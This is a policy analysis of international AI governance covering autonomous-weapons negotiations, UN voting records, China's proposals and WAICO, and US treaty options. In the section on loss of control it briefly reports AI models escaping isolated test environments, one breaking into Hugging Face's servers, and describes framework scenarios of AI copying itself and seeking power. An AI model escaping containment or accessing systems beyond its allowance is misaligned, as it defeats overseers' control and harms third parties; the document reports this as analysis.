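**The United States** opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to most accounts. It argues that existing law governs these weapons, while the ICRC replies that this law does not sufficiently address their specific risks. In its September statement, the United States asked for a mandate lasting several years, more meetings and specialised subgroups, and did not rule out a treaty. That position was more moderate than the later proposal for a non-binding text. According to Military Times, India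 and Turkey also preferred guidelines. India told the preparatory meeting that it wanted more time to deliberate and did not want new technologies stigmatised.

**China's** Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". This condition allows China to sound more cooperative than Washington without committing to a date. At the September meeting, its delegate welcomed the group's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" next mandate, but did not call for treaty negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute Ifri told AFP that China maintains a calculated ambiguity. China also benefits from the consensus rule, since American and Russian opposition spares it from having to decide.

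**Britain, France and Germany** proposed negotiations on an instrument whose legal status would remain open, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters. France's delegate said in September that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", but that France would accept a compromise. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not specify its form. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for treaty negotiations. Some accounts claim that the three countries preferred a non-binding text, but their positions do not clearly show this.

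IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. This conflicts with Coyle's account unless France and Germany wanted a treaty but would settle for less, which would fit France's statement.

The **European Union's** joint statements have called for human control over lethal force. They have also supported banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others. EU members agree less on what legal form the rules should take. Austria, Belgium and Ireland co-sponsored the proposal for negotiations, while Germany and France were more flexible. Because the members have to agree on a joint position, it tends to be no more ambitious than the most cautious of them will allow.

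### China's narrow definition of what to ban

The value of China's support for a treaty depends on which weapons the treaty would ban. In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its position paper that year listed five characteristics of such weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China applied almost the same list to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from "acceptable" ones.

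The list leaves out a lot, including some loitering munitions. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The list would leave out, for example, one that an army has programmed to find and attack air-defence radars without further approval, but that an operator can recall until the final dive.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's papers | Does the munition have it? |
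|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point during the task | Probably not, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and injures regardless of conditions, situation and target | No, if it can reliably recognise radars |
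| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, because its software is fixed |

The munition is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but it has only one of the five characteristics China lists. It would probably count as acceptable under the 2022 paper, since that category includes highly autonomous weapons that comply with humanitarian law and that humans can suspend at any time.

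Without the recall link, the munition would be impossible to stop and perhaps fully autonomous, but it would still lack two of the five characteristics, because it would attack only radars and would not learn. A weapon with all five would kill indiscriminately, which existing law already forbids, and its abilities would grow unpredictably, which few armies would want. A ban limited to such weapons would therefore require China and its rivals to give up almost nothing.

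China presents the five as the basic characteristics of one kind of weapon, so the natural reading is that a weapon must have them all. But China does not state this explicitly in its papers and describes the list as not exhaustive, so a generous reader could treat the characteristics as warning signs. The recall test also has a practical weakness. An enemy can jam the radio link, so a munition that is acceptable at launch could become impossible to stop during the attack.

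Some more recent Chinese statements are broader. In May 2026, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, the head of China's delegation, Meng Xiangqing, said that China opposes developing or using lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he also repeated the proviso that conditions must be mature. His position would rule out the radar-hunting munition if "human control" means that a person approves each attack, but not if an off switch is enough.

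### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all member states, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The two totals differ mainly because some countries miss one of the votes. Each cell shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

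| Year | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5–9 | None reported by early December |

The committee totals come from the United Nations for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and AFP's report in Excélsior for 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the full Assembly's first two votes, and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the third.

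Support stayed roughly the same while the resolutions became more demanding. Human Rights Watch reports that the 2024 resolution did not mandate treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate. Two years later, the committee approved a call to negotiate, with 163 votes in favor.

In 2025 the General Assembly also voted on two resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on AI in nuclear command. Its First Committee approved the first by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the second by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted the first by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the second by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its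 First Committee* (2025).

The next table compares the first and latest votes on autonomous weapons with the two votes of 2025. "For" means that a power was not listed as opposing or abstaining. "Not against" means that a power did not vote against but may have abstained, because the published accounts name all the opponents but not everyone who abstained.

| Power | Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, committee, 2026 | Military AI, full Assembly, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, 2025 |
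|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | For | Not against |
| United States | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | For | Not against | For | Against |
| France | For | Not against | For | Against |
| Germany | For | Not against | For | Not against |
| India | Against | Not against | For | Not against |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Against | Against |

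The United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons between the Biden and Trump administrations. The texts put to a vote also asked for different things, so the votes alone do not show how much of the shift was due to the new president. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Belarus and North Korea as the two countries that joined the United States in voting against in 2026. China abstained in 2023, when the UN General Assembly asked only for a report, and again in 2026, when a UN committee called for negotiations. These abstentions suggest that China does not actively support a treaty now, and they are consistent with a policy of waiting.

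Britain and France are usually more willing than the United States to support such texts, but they joined it and Russia in opposing the nuclear resolution. The Assembly demanded in the resolution that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The three Western nuclear powers had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes do not show that they want machines to decide on a launch. They probably objected because the resolution covers communications as well as launch decisions, or because it refers to eliminating nuclear weapons.

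### Declarations outside the United Nations

Governments have also produced non-binding texts on military AI at smaller meetings. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, endorsed the first summit's Call to Action. The hosts did not invite Russia.

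At the same summit, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsers say they will review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version that other governments endorsed from November 2023 did not. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, including Britain, France and Germany, but not China, Russia or India.

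The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, Pathways to Action. Britain, France and Germany endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

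China made similar choices on civilian AI, endorsing the general Bletchley text and then declining the more specific Seoul statement. The American refusal in A Coruña came after a change of government and is consistent with later US votes at the United Nations.

No country can veto a REAIM text, so the hosts can publish it with whichever governments agree. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any party can block a text. The United States, China and Russia all accepted the CCW's September 2026 elements, which are weaker than most parties wanted, but none of the three endorsed REAIM's A Coruña document.

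## China: what it proposes, signs and refuses

China has published proposals for governing AI since October 2023. It consistently asks for equal treatment of all countries and a leading role for the United Nations, but it has said much less about the limits it would accept on its own companies and armed forces. It has also started one AI treaty, the July 2026 agreement that founds the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). As far as published accounts show, that treaty does not restrict what anyone may build.

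### What China asks for

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. China opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers, and supported UN talks on an international institution for AI. It also called for AI to stay under human control and for governments to test systems according to their level of risk.

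In July 2025 China followed this with a more practical Global AI Governance Action Plan. It proposes common technical standards, a widely recognised safety framework, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. Much of the plan is about giving developing countries better access to computing, data and skills.

Xi returned to these themes on 17 July 2026, when he opened that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. He also said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

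A few days later, Chinese diplomats submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on cyber security in New York. According to Global Times (2026), China said that countries should not use cyberattacks to damage each other's critical infrastructure, and that each should be free to choose its own approach to AI and whose products it buys. It also asked for a global standard and system for testing how much cyber risk large AI models pose.

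The foreign ministry took a similar position in September, when several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said governments should strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and that no country or company could find solutions alone. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), he also said the UN should play the main role.

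Some of these demands would require little of China. The table shows who would have to change what they do if other governments accepted each demand, and what China has promised so far.

| What China asks for | Who would have to change | What China has promised |
|---|---|---|
| No technology blocs or barriers | Mainly the United States, which limits sales of advanced chips to China | Nothing specific |
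| Each country's right to choose its own AI rules | Supporters of uniform global rules | Nothing specific |
| UN leadership | Mainly the United States, which voted against the UN panel's members | Support for UN bodies that cannot bind it |
| Help for developing countries | Richer countries, including China | 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system in 30 countries |
| No cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Every state with the means to attack, including China | Acceptance of a non-binding UN norm from 2015 |
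| A global test standard for the cyber risk of large models | Developers in all countries, including China | Nothing specific |

China promised a specific number of training places by a set date. Its international statements on dangerous AI include no numbers or deadlines, so it would be hard to tell whether China had kept to them. The proposed test standard is the most interesting item on the list because Chinese companies would also have to meet it. But a standard only measures risk, and China has not said what should happen to a model that does badly.

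China has tended to decline the more specific texts, such as the Seoul ministerial statement and the later REAIM documents. It also has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

The Chinese government imposes binding rules on AI companies at home. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes duties for developers, state-backed standards and security assessments. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while regulators finished rules on generative AI. China can change these rules whenever it likes, so they do not commit it to anything towards other countries. But they would make a treaty with similar content easier to join, because Chinese companies would already be meeting its requirements.

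### What WAICO obliges its members to do

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) gives the number of signatories but does not name the other countries. It describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its members want to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction".

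China Daily mentions no limit on training AI systems, no duty to test them and no inspections. Agreements that set up an international organisation usually require members to help fund it, take part in its governing bodies and recognise its legal status. A government could do all of this without changing how its companies build AI.

Chinese descriptions of WAICO concentrate on access to AI. *Beyond the AI race*, a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), groups WAICO with the training places as a way to let more countries benefit from AI. The commentary also lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological misuse among the risks of frontier AI, but it does not present WAICO as a means of controlling those risks.

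WAICO's members could expand its role later, for example by agreeing on safety standards or a way to report incidents. Those standards would apply to American developers only if the United States joined or the companies chose to follow them. For now, WAICO shows that China will sign an AI treaty about cooperation, but not that it would sign one restricting Chinese developers, which would be much harder for it to accept.

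### How Chinese policy treats loss of control

China's most detailed official description of loss of control is in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Experts first released it in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It is guidance for industry and government, not law. The framework says that a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power cannot be ruled out, and that such a system might compete with humans for control.

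The Seoul ministerial statement, which China did not endorse four months earlier, also covers some of this behaviour, such as models copying themselves. China therefore probably objected to something else about the Seoul text, perhaps its support for outside evaluations or the group of countries that wrote it.

According to CNA, the second version of the framework, from September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and sought power. It also added the prevention of loss of control to the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

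Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, during the American debate about slowing down. The new version updates the classification of risks and the recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, ETV Bharat reports.

Regulators have turned part of this concern into policy for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" among agents' security risks. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

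Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. The phrase generally means any situation that falls short of control, so it does not clearly separate an agent that deletes the wrong files from an AI that competes with humanity for power. A treaty would need a more precise definition, or governments could agree to prevent loss of control while meaning different things by it.

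In a July 2026 incident disclosed by OpenAI, two of its models escaped from an isolated cyber security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on Qiushi's website, Zhong (2026) reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong blamed the American approach of leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, but also criticised the EU's strict rules for holding back innovation.

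Zhong's explanation looked weaker a month later, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the isolation of a test that Britain's AI Security Institute was running. Officials in Beijing do not seem to think Chinese models are exempt from this risk. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

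Not all party publications share this concern. In June 2026 the researcher Yang Jianlei wrote that AI is a tool of production without independent consciousness, and that people panic about machines replacing humans because they don't understand the technology. His essay appeared in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a collection in Hongqi Wengao, another party theory journal.

### The Qiushi article of November 2026

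Qiushi's print edition carried a much starker warning on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so some readers may not take it to mean AI that rapidly improves itself.

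The warning takes up one sentence of a long article. Qing gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow negotiations and overlapping forums. Qing also accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States above all, of using export controls and small groups of countries to keep others out.

Specialists disagree about how much the article matters. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also notes that others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that it does not call for slower development.

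*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), which Qiushi published in May, presents faster development of AI as a strategic question for China. Yu Xiaohui heads a state research academy and signed with his title, so readers can take the article as an expert's opinion. The November article is signed "Qing Yuan", with no title or employer. That makes it look more like the journal's view, but it also means no official has taken responsibility for the warning.

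On 27 November Qiushi's website published a shorter piece, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which repeats the article's remedies but omits the sentence on human survival. The omission is not necessarily a retreat, since the piece is mainly about remedies and refers readers to the full article. The remedies are cautious. It proposes that governments start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust before they attempt anything harder. It also calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but doesn't identify any.

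The idea that AI might threaten human survival had already appeared on the CAC's website before it reached the journal in which the party explains its thinking to its own officials. Publication in the journal probably makes it safer for Chinese officials and scholars to raise the subject, but it does not commit the government to any particular rule.

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to moderate the pace of frontier development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. According to CNA, the state newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook".

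The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei has long supported American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and a slowdown combined with those limits could preserve the American lead. But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still address a real danger, and Chinese regulators have described much the same danger. China Daily also objected that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". That objection to being left out does not rule out joining a framework that China helps to write.

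Beijing did not become more receptive during the autumn. In November a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would also panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. Global Times replied with *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, which called the prediction a work of fiction and contrasted China's steady progress with the American argument over whether to slow down.

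Chinese experts are more divided than the state newspapers suggest. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down slightly and secure the foundations than to rush into catastrophe. He also wanted an international body with the power to act. China Daily published an English version under the heading "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026).

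Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, takes nearly the opposite view. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that China should not restrict AI merely because of fears, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would limit only systems that could exceed their designed bounds or change their own goals. A ban on such systems could matter if inspectors had to prove that a model was safe before its release. A ban that covered only systems that had already changed their goals would resemble China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict almost nothing that a developer wants to build.

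Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has suggested that countries agree on shared levels of risk instead of fixed red lines. CICIR is a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, so its scholars may know what officials would accept, but they do not speak for the government.

Under a red line, governments would forbid something outright, such as releasing a model that can copy itself onto other computers. Shared levels would give them a common scale for judging how dangerous a model or an incident is. Each government could decide on its own response, unless they also agreed on what to do at each level. Shared levels alone would be easier for Beijing to accept and easier to update as the technology changes, but they would be much weaker, because two governments could agree that a system is extremely dangerous and still let their companies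 build it.

The idea is close to China's request for a global test standard, and even to the Seoul ministers' risk thresholds, so China might accept thresholds it helped set.

Other Chinese scholars look to nuclear arms control. Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed systems modelled on nuclear non-proliferation for monitoring AI misuse and sharing information about it. He also wants clear red lines between China and the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) presents his proposal in its headline as a demand from Beijing, although it comes from one scholar's newspaper article.

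Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against copying nuclear controls for AI. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and in how it affects security, and that comparisons with the Cold War reduce the problem to two superpowers and ignore everyone else. That last point is close to the Chinese government's preference for talks that include developing countries.

### Who decides, and how China ratifies a treaty

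Xi would almost certainly make the final decision on a treaty about dangerous AI. He leads the party commissions on foreign affairs, national security and cyberspace, as well as the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to Yu, Xi has also chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI.

The institutions below him have different priorities. The foreign ministry negotiates and wants influence at the UN. The CAC writes many of the rules for AI companies, while the economic ministries want AI in every industry. The Ministry of State Security worries about foreign threats. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

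Security officials have also asked for tighter rules at home. Fu Xiaoqiang, CICIR's president, wrote in a party newspaper in November that institutions were lagging behind technology. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wanted faster legislation on AI, stronger central party leadership over national security, and less dependence on foreign technology. An official with these priorities might welcome strict rules for Chinese companies but still object to foreign inspectors.

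A 1990 law sets out China's formal steps for concluding treaties. After China signs a treaty that needs ratification, the foreign ministry, usually with the other ministries concerned, sends it to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council reviews the treaty and passes it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. If the Standing Committee approves, the president ratifies the treaty, and the foreign ministry notifies the other parties.

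China's Standing Committee must approve political treaties, treaties that differ from Chinese law, and treaties whose own text provides for ratification. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements by itself. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would probably need the Standing Committee's approval, since it could conflict with Chinese laws on data and state secrets.

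In practice, party leaders decide whether to ratify a treaty before the Standing Committee votes, so ratification can be quick. The Committee approved the Paris climate agreement less than five months after China signed it in 2016. When the leaders prefer to wait, a treaty can remain unratified indefinitely. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and still has not ratified it. A Chinese signature on an AI treaty would therefore be reassuring mainly if China ratified the treaty soon afterward.

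### Concern, influence or protection

Some specialists think Chinese concern about dangerous AI is sincere. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* formed the same impression from unofficial talks between experts from the two countries covering loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks.

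In April 2026 the prominent Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Western colleagues in London, where the participants signed a joint statement. They warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to use some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement is good evidence of what leading scientists think, but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's position, because the government also has economic and military aims.

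The government may be more worried about dangers other than human extinction. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's September essay does not mention extinction. Chen's main concern was that fake videos and influence operations could undermine social stability. Chen also listed a threat to the security of China's political regime, Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

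In China, AI "safety" can include censorship. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that standards written in the name of AI safety require companies to filter training data in ways that fit the party's control of information. These rules would do little to stop a model from escaping a test. Yet if an agreement only required each country to enforce its own safety standards, China could comply by enforcing them.

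Another reading is that China mainly wants influence among developing countries. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng openly argues for this in *China's AI Strategy*, which is available in translation. He urges Beijing to adopt a "land-grabbing" mentality and use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. The training places and WAICO would suit such a strategy. But one scholar's advice does not prove the government's motive, and developing countries may want the help whatever China's reasons.

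China's proposals would also protect it from American rules. If every country could choose its own AI policy and none could restrict technology in the name of national security, the United States would find it harder to justify its chip controls, and China would have grounds to refuse outside supervision of its developers. Self-protection is consistent with much of the position paper, but it does not explain why regulators wrote about AI competing with humans for control when the guidance was meant for Chinese companies.

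The Chinese government most likely has mixed motives. It can fear loss of control, want customers for Chinese AI and resent American restrictions at the same time, and different ministries probably have different priorities. China's position on a treaty would depend on which aim wins when these aims conflict, and so far it has rarely had to choose in public.

Many Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, so foreign institutes can already test those models after release. If China also let foreign testers examine models before release, it would give up some secrecy and gain little influence in return, so the most likely reason would be genuine concern about dangerous AI.

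The mandatory standard for AI agents will also help show whether the government fears loss of control or mainly wants to control information. Rules meant mainly to control information could be limited to products that the public uses. A government that feared loss of control would also cover systems that companies have not released, since the models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during an internal test.

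WAICO's first budgets and decisions will show whether its members fund testing and incident reports or only training and Chinese technology. A Chinese refusal to accept any limit on frontier AI until the United States lifted its chip controls would be harder to interpret. China might be using safety to gain an economic advantage, or it might sincerely want a limit but fear that accepting one while short of chips would leave it permanently behind.

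## The United States: from sponsoring declarations to opposing global rules

In 2023 and 2024 the United States helped write many of the joint texts on AI. The Biden administration led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and launched the political declaration on military AI. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. But it never proposed a treaty to limit frontier AI. It came closest to a legal commitment in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States has not ratified.

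Biden also imposed some rules at home. His executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three weeks later his administration refused to sign the Paris text.

That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. But in the same week Trump proposed to the General Assembly that an AI system help check whether countries were complying with the Biological Weapons Convention.

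### Two statements on 19 November 2026

Trump rejected global rules most bluntly at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", using his administration's abbreviation of "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

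On the same day, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulating AI for safety reasons and wanted to work together on sensible rules. Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026), in *Trump*, describe this as support for moderate regulation. The Chinese embassy in Washington was vaguer, saying the two countries should coordinate more closely to keep AI under human control.

The two statements are compatible because a government can refuse to let an international body regulate its companies and still make a narrow agreement with one rival. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without giving the UN any authority over them. An agreement with China could likewise leave each government to enforce the rules on its own developers.

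The November remarks also continued a position that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had held for two months. In September he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. On 10 November he said the two countries would cooperate to reduce risks while competing for the lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

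The Fox interview is harder to reconcile with what Trump said on 29 September. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies. Days earlier, he and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump may have changed his mind by November, or he may not think of safety alerts as "governing" AI.

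Bessent's comments support the second explanation. On 20 November he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration seems willing to accept commitments that would not slow American developers, but it has not said it would accept a limit that would slow them, even if China accepted the same limit.

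This doesn't explain the American vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel, since the panel's annual report would not slow any company. The administration probably also objects to UN bodies regardless of their powers.

### Three legal routes to a binding agreement

Under American law, Trump or a later president could make a binding agreement with China in three ways. All three bind the United States equally under international law, but they need different approval at home.

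| Route | Approval at home | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty under Article II of the Constitution | Two-thirds of the senators present | New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons (approved 71–26 in 2010) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A law or joint resolution that passes both houses of Congress | The interim US–Soviet agreement on missiles of 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | None beyond the president's own powers | The US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea of 1972 |

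Senate approval for a treaty is hard to win. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed with 61 votes in favour and 38 against, even though supporters argued that it would require no change to American law.

A congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in each house on the final vote. But the Senate's usual rules require 60 votes to end debate, so this route is easier than a treaty but still normally requires some support from both parties. Presidents have used it mostly for trade agreements.

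A sole executive agreement is the quickest kind of agreement to make, and it would suit an incident channel, which mainly requires officials to answer calls and share information. It would not work for a limit on frontier AI, because a president usually cannot create new duties for companies like OpenAI or Google without a law from Congress. An arms control law also bars the president from agreeing to limit the armed forces or their weapons "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or new legislation. That law would probably cover an agreement to give up certain autonomous weapons.

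A later president could leave any of the three fairly easily. Presidents have long withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued him, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, although a president might argue that such a law is unconstitutional.

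Under international law, the notice period for leaving an agreement depends on the agreement's text, not on how the president joined it. A sole executive agreement with a one-year exit clause therefore takes longer to leave than a treaty with a six-month clause.

Domestic legislation would make more difference than the choice of route. If Congress passed a law requiring companies to test their models in order to carry out an agreement with China, the requirement would survive a later president's withdrawal from the agreement unless Congress repealed the law or had tied it to the agreement. A sole executive agreement usually comes with no new law, so its domestic effects could end as soon as a president left it.

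### What the United States has signed and left

The United States has often signed agreements without ratifying them, and it has left several that it had joined.

| Agreement | How the United States joined or signed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed in 1995 | No president has sent it to the Senate |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed in 1996 | The Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against |
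| Arms Trade Treaty | Signed in 2013 | Trump announced in 2019 that the United States would not join |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Ratified in 1972 | President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | Ratified in 1993 | Trump withdrew in 2020 |
| Paris climate agreement | President Barack Obama accepted it in 2016 without a Senate vote | Trump left in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026 |

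The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is probably the most worrying example for China. The Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2, and it had lasted for thirty years, but President George W. Bush could withdraw simply by giving six months' notice. US membership in the Paris climate agreement changed three times in six years because each president could join or leave without Congress's approval.

The United States has, however, joined binding agreements on other dangerous technologies. It has been a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, and in 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private American chemical plants. It accepted these intrusive rules for its own industry when chemical weapons had lost most of their military value to it, which American leaders do not believe is true of AI.

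Other governments would thus have little reason to rely on an American signature on an AI agreement until the United States ratified it. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask for benefits before the next American election.

### Pressure for rules, and fear of losing the lead

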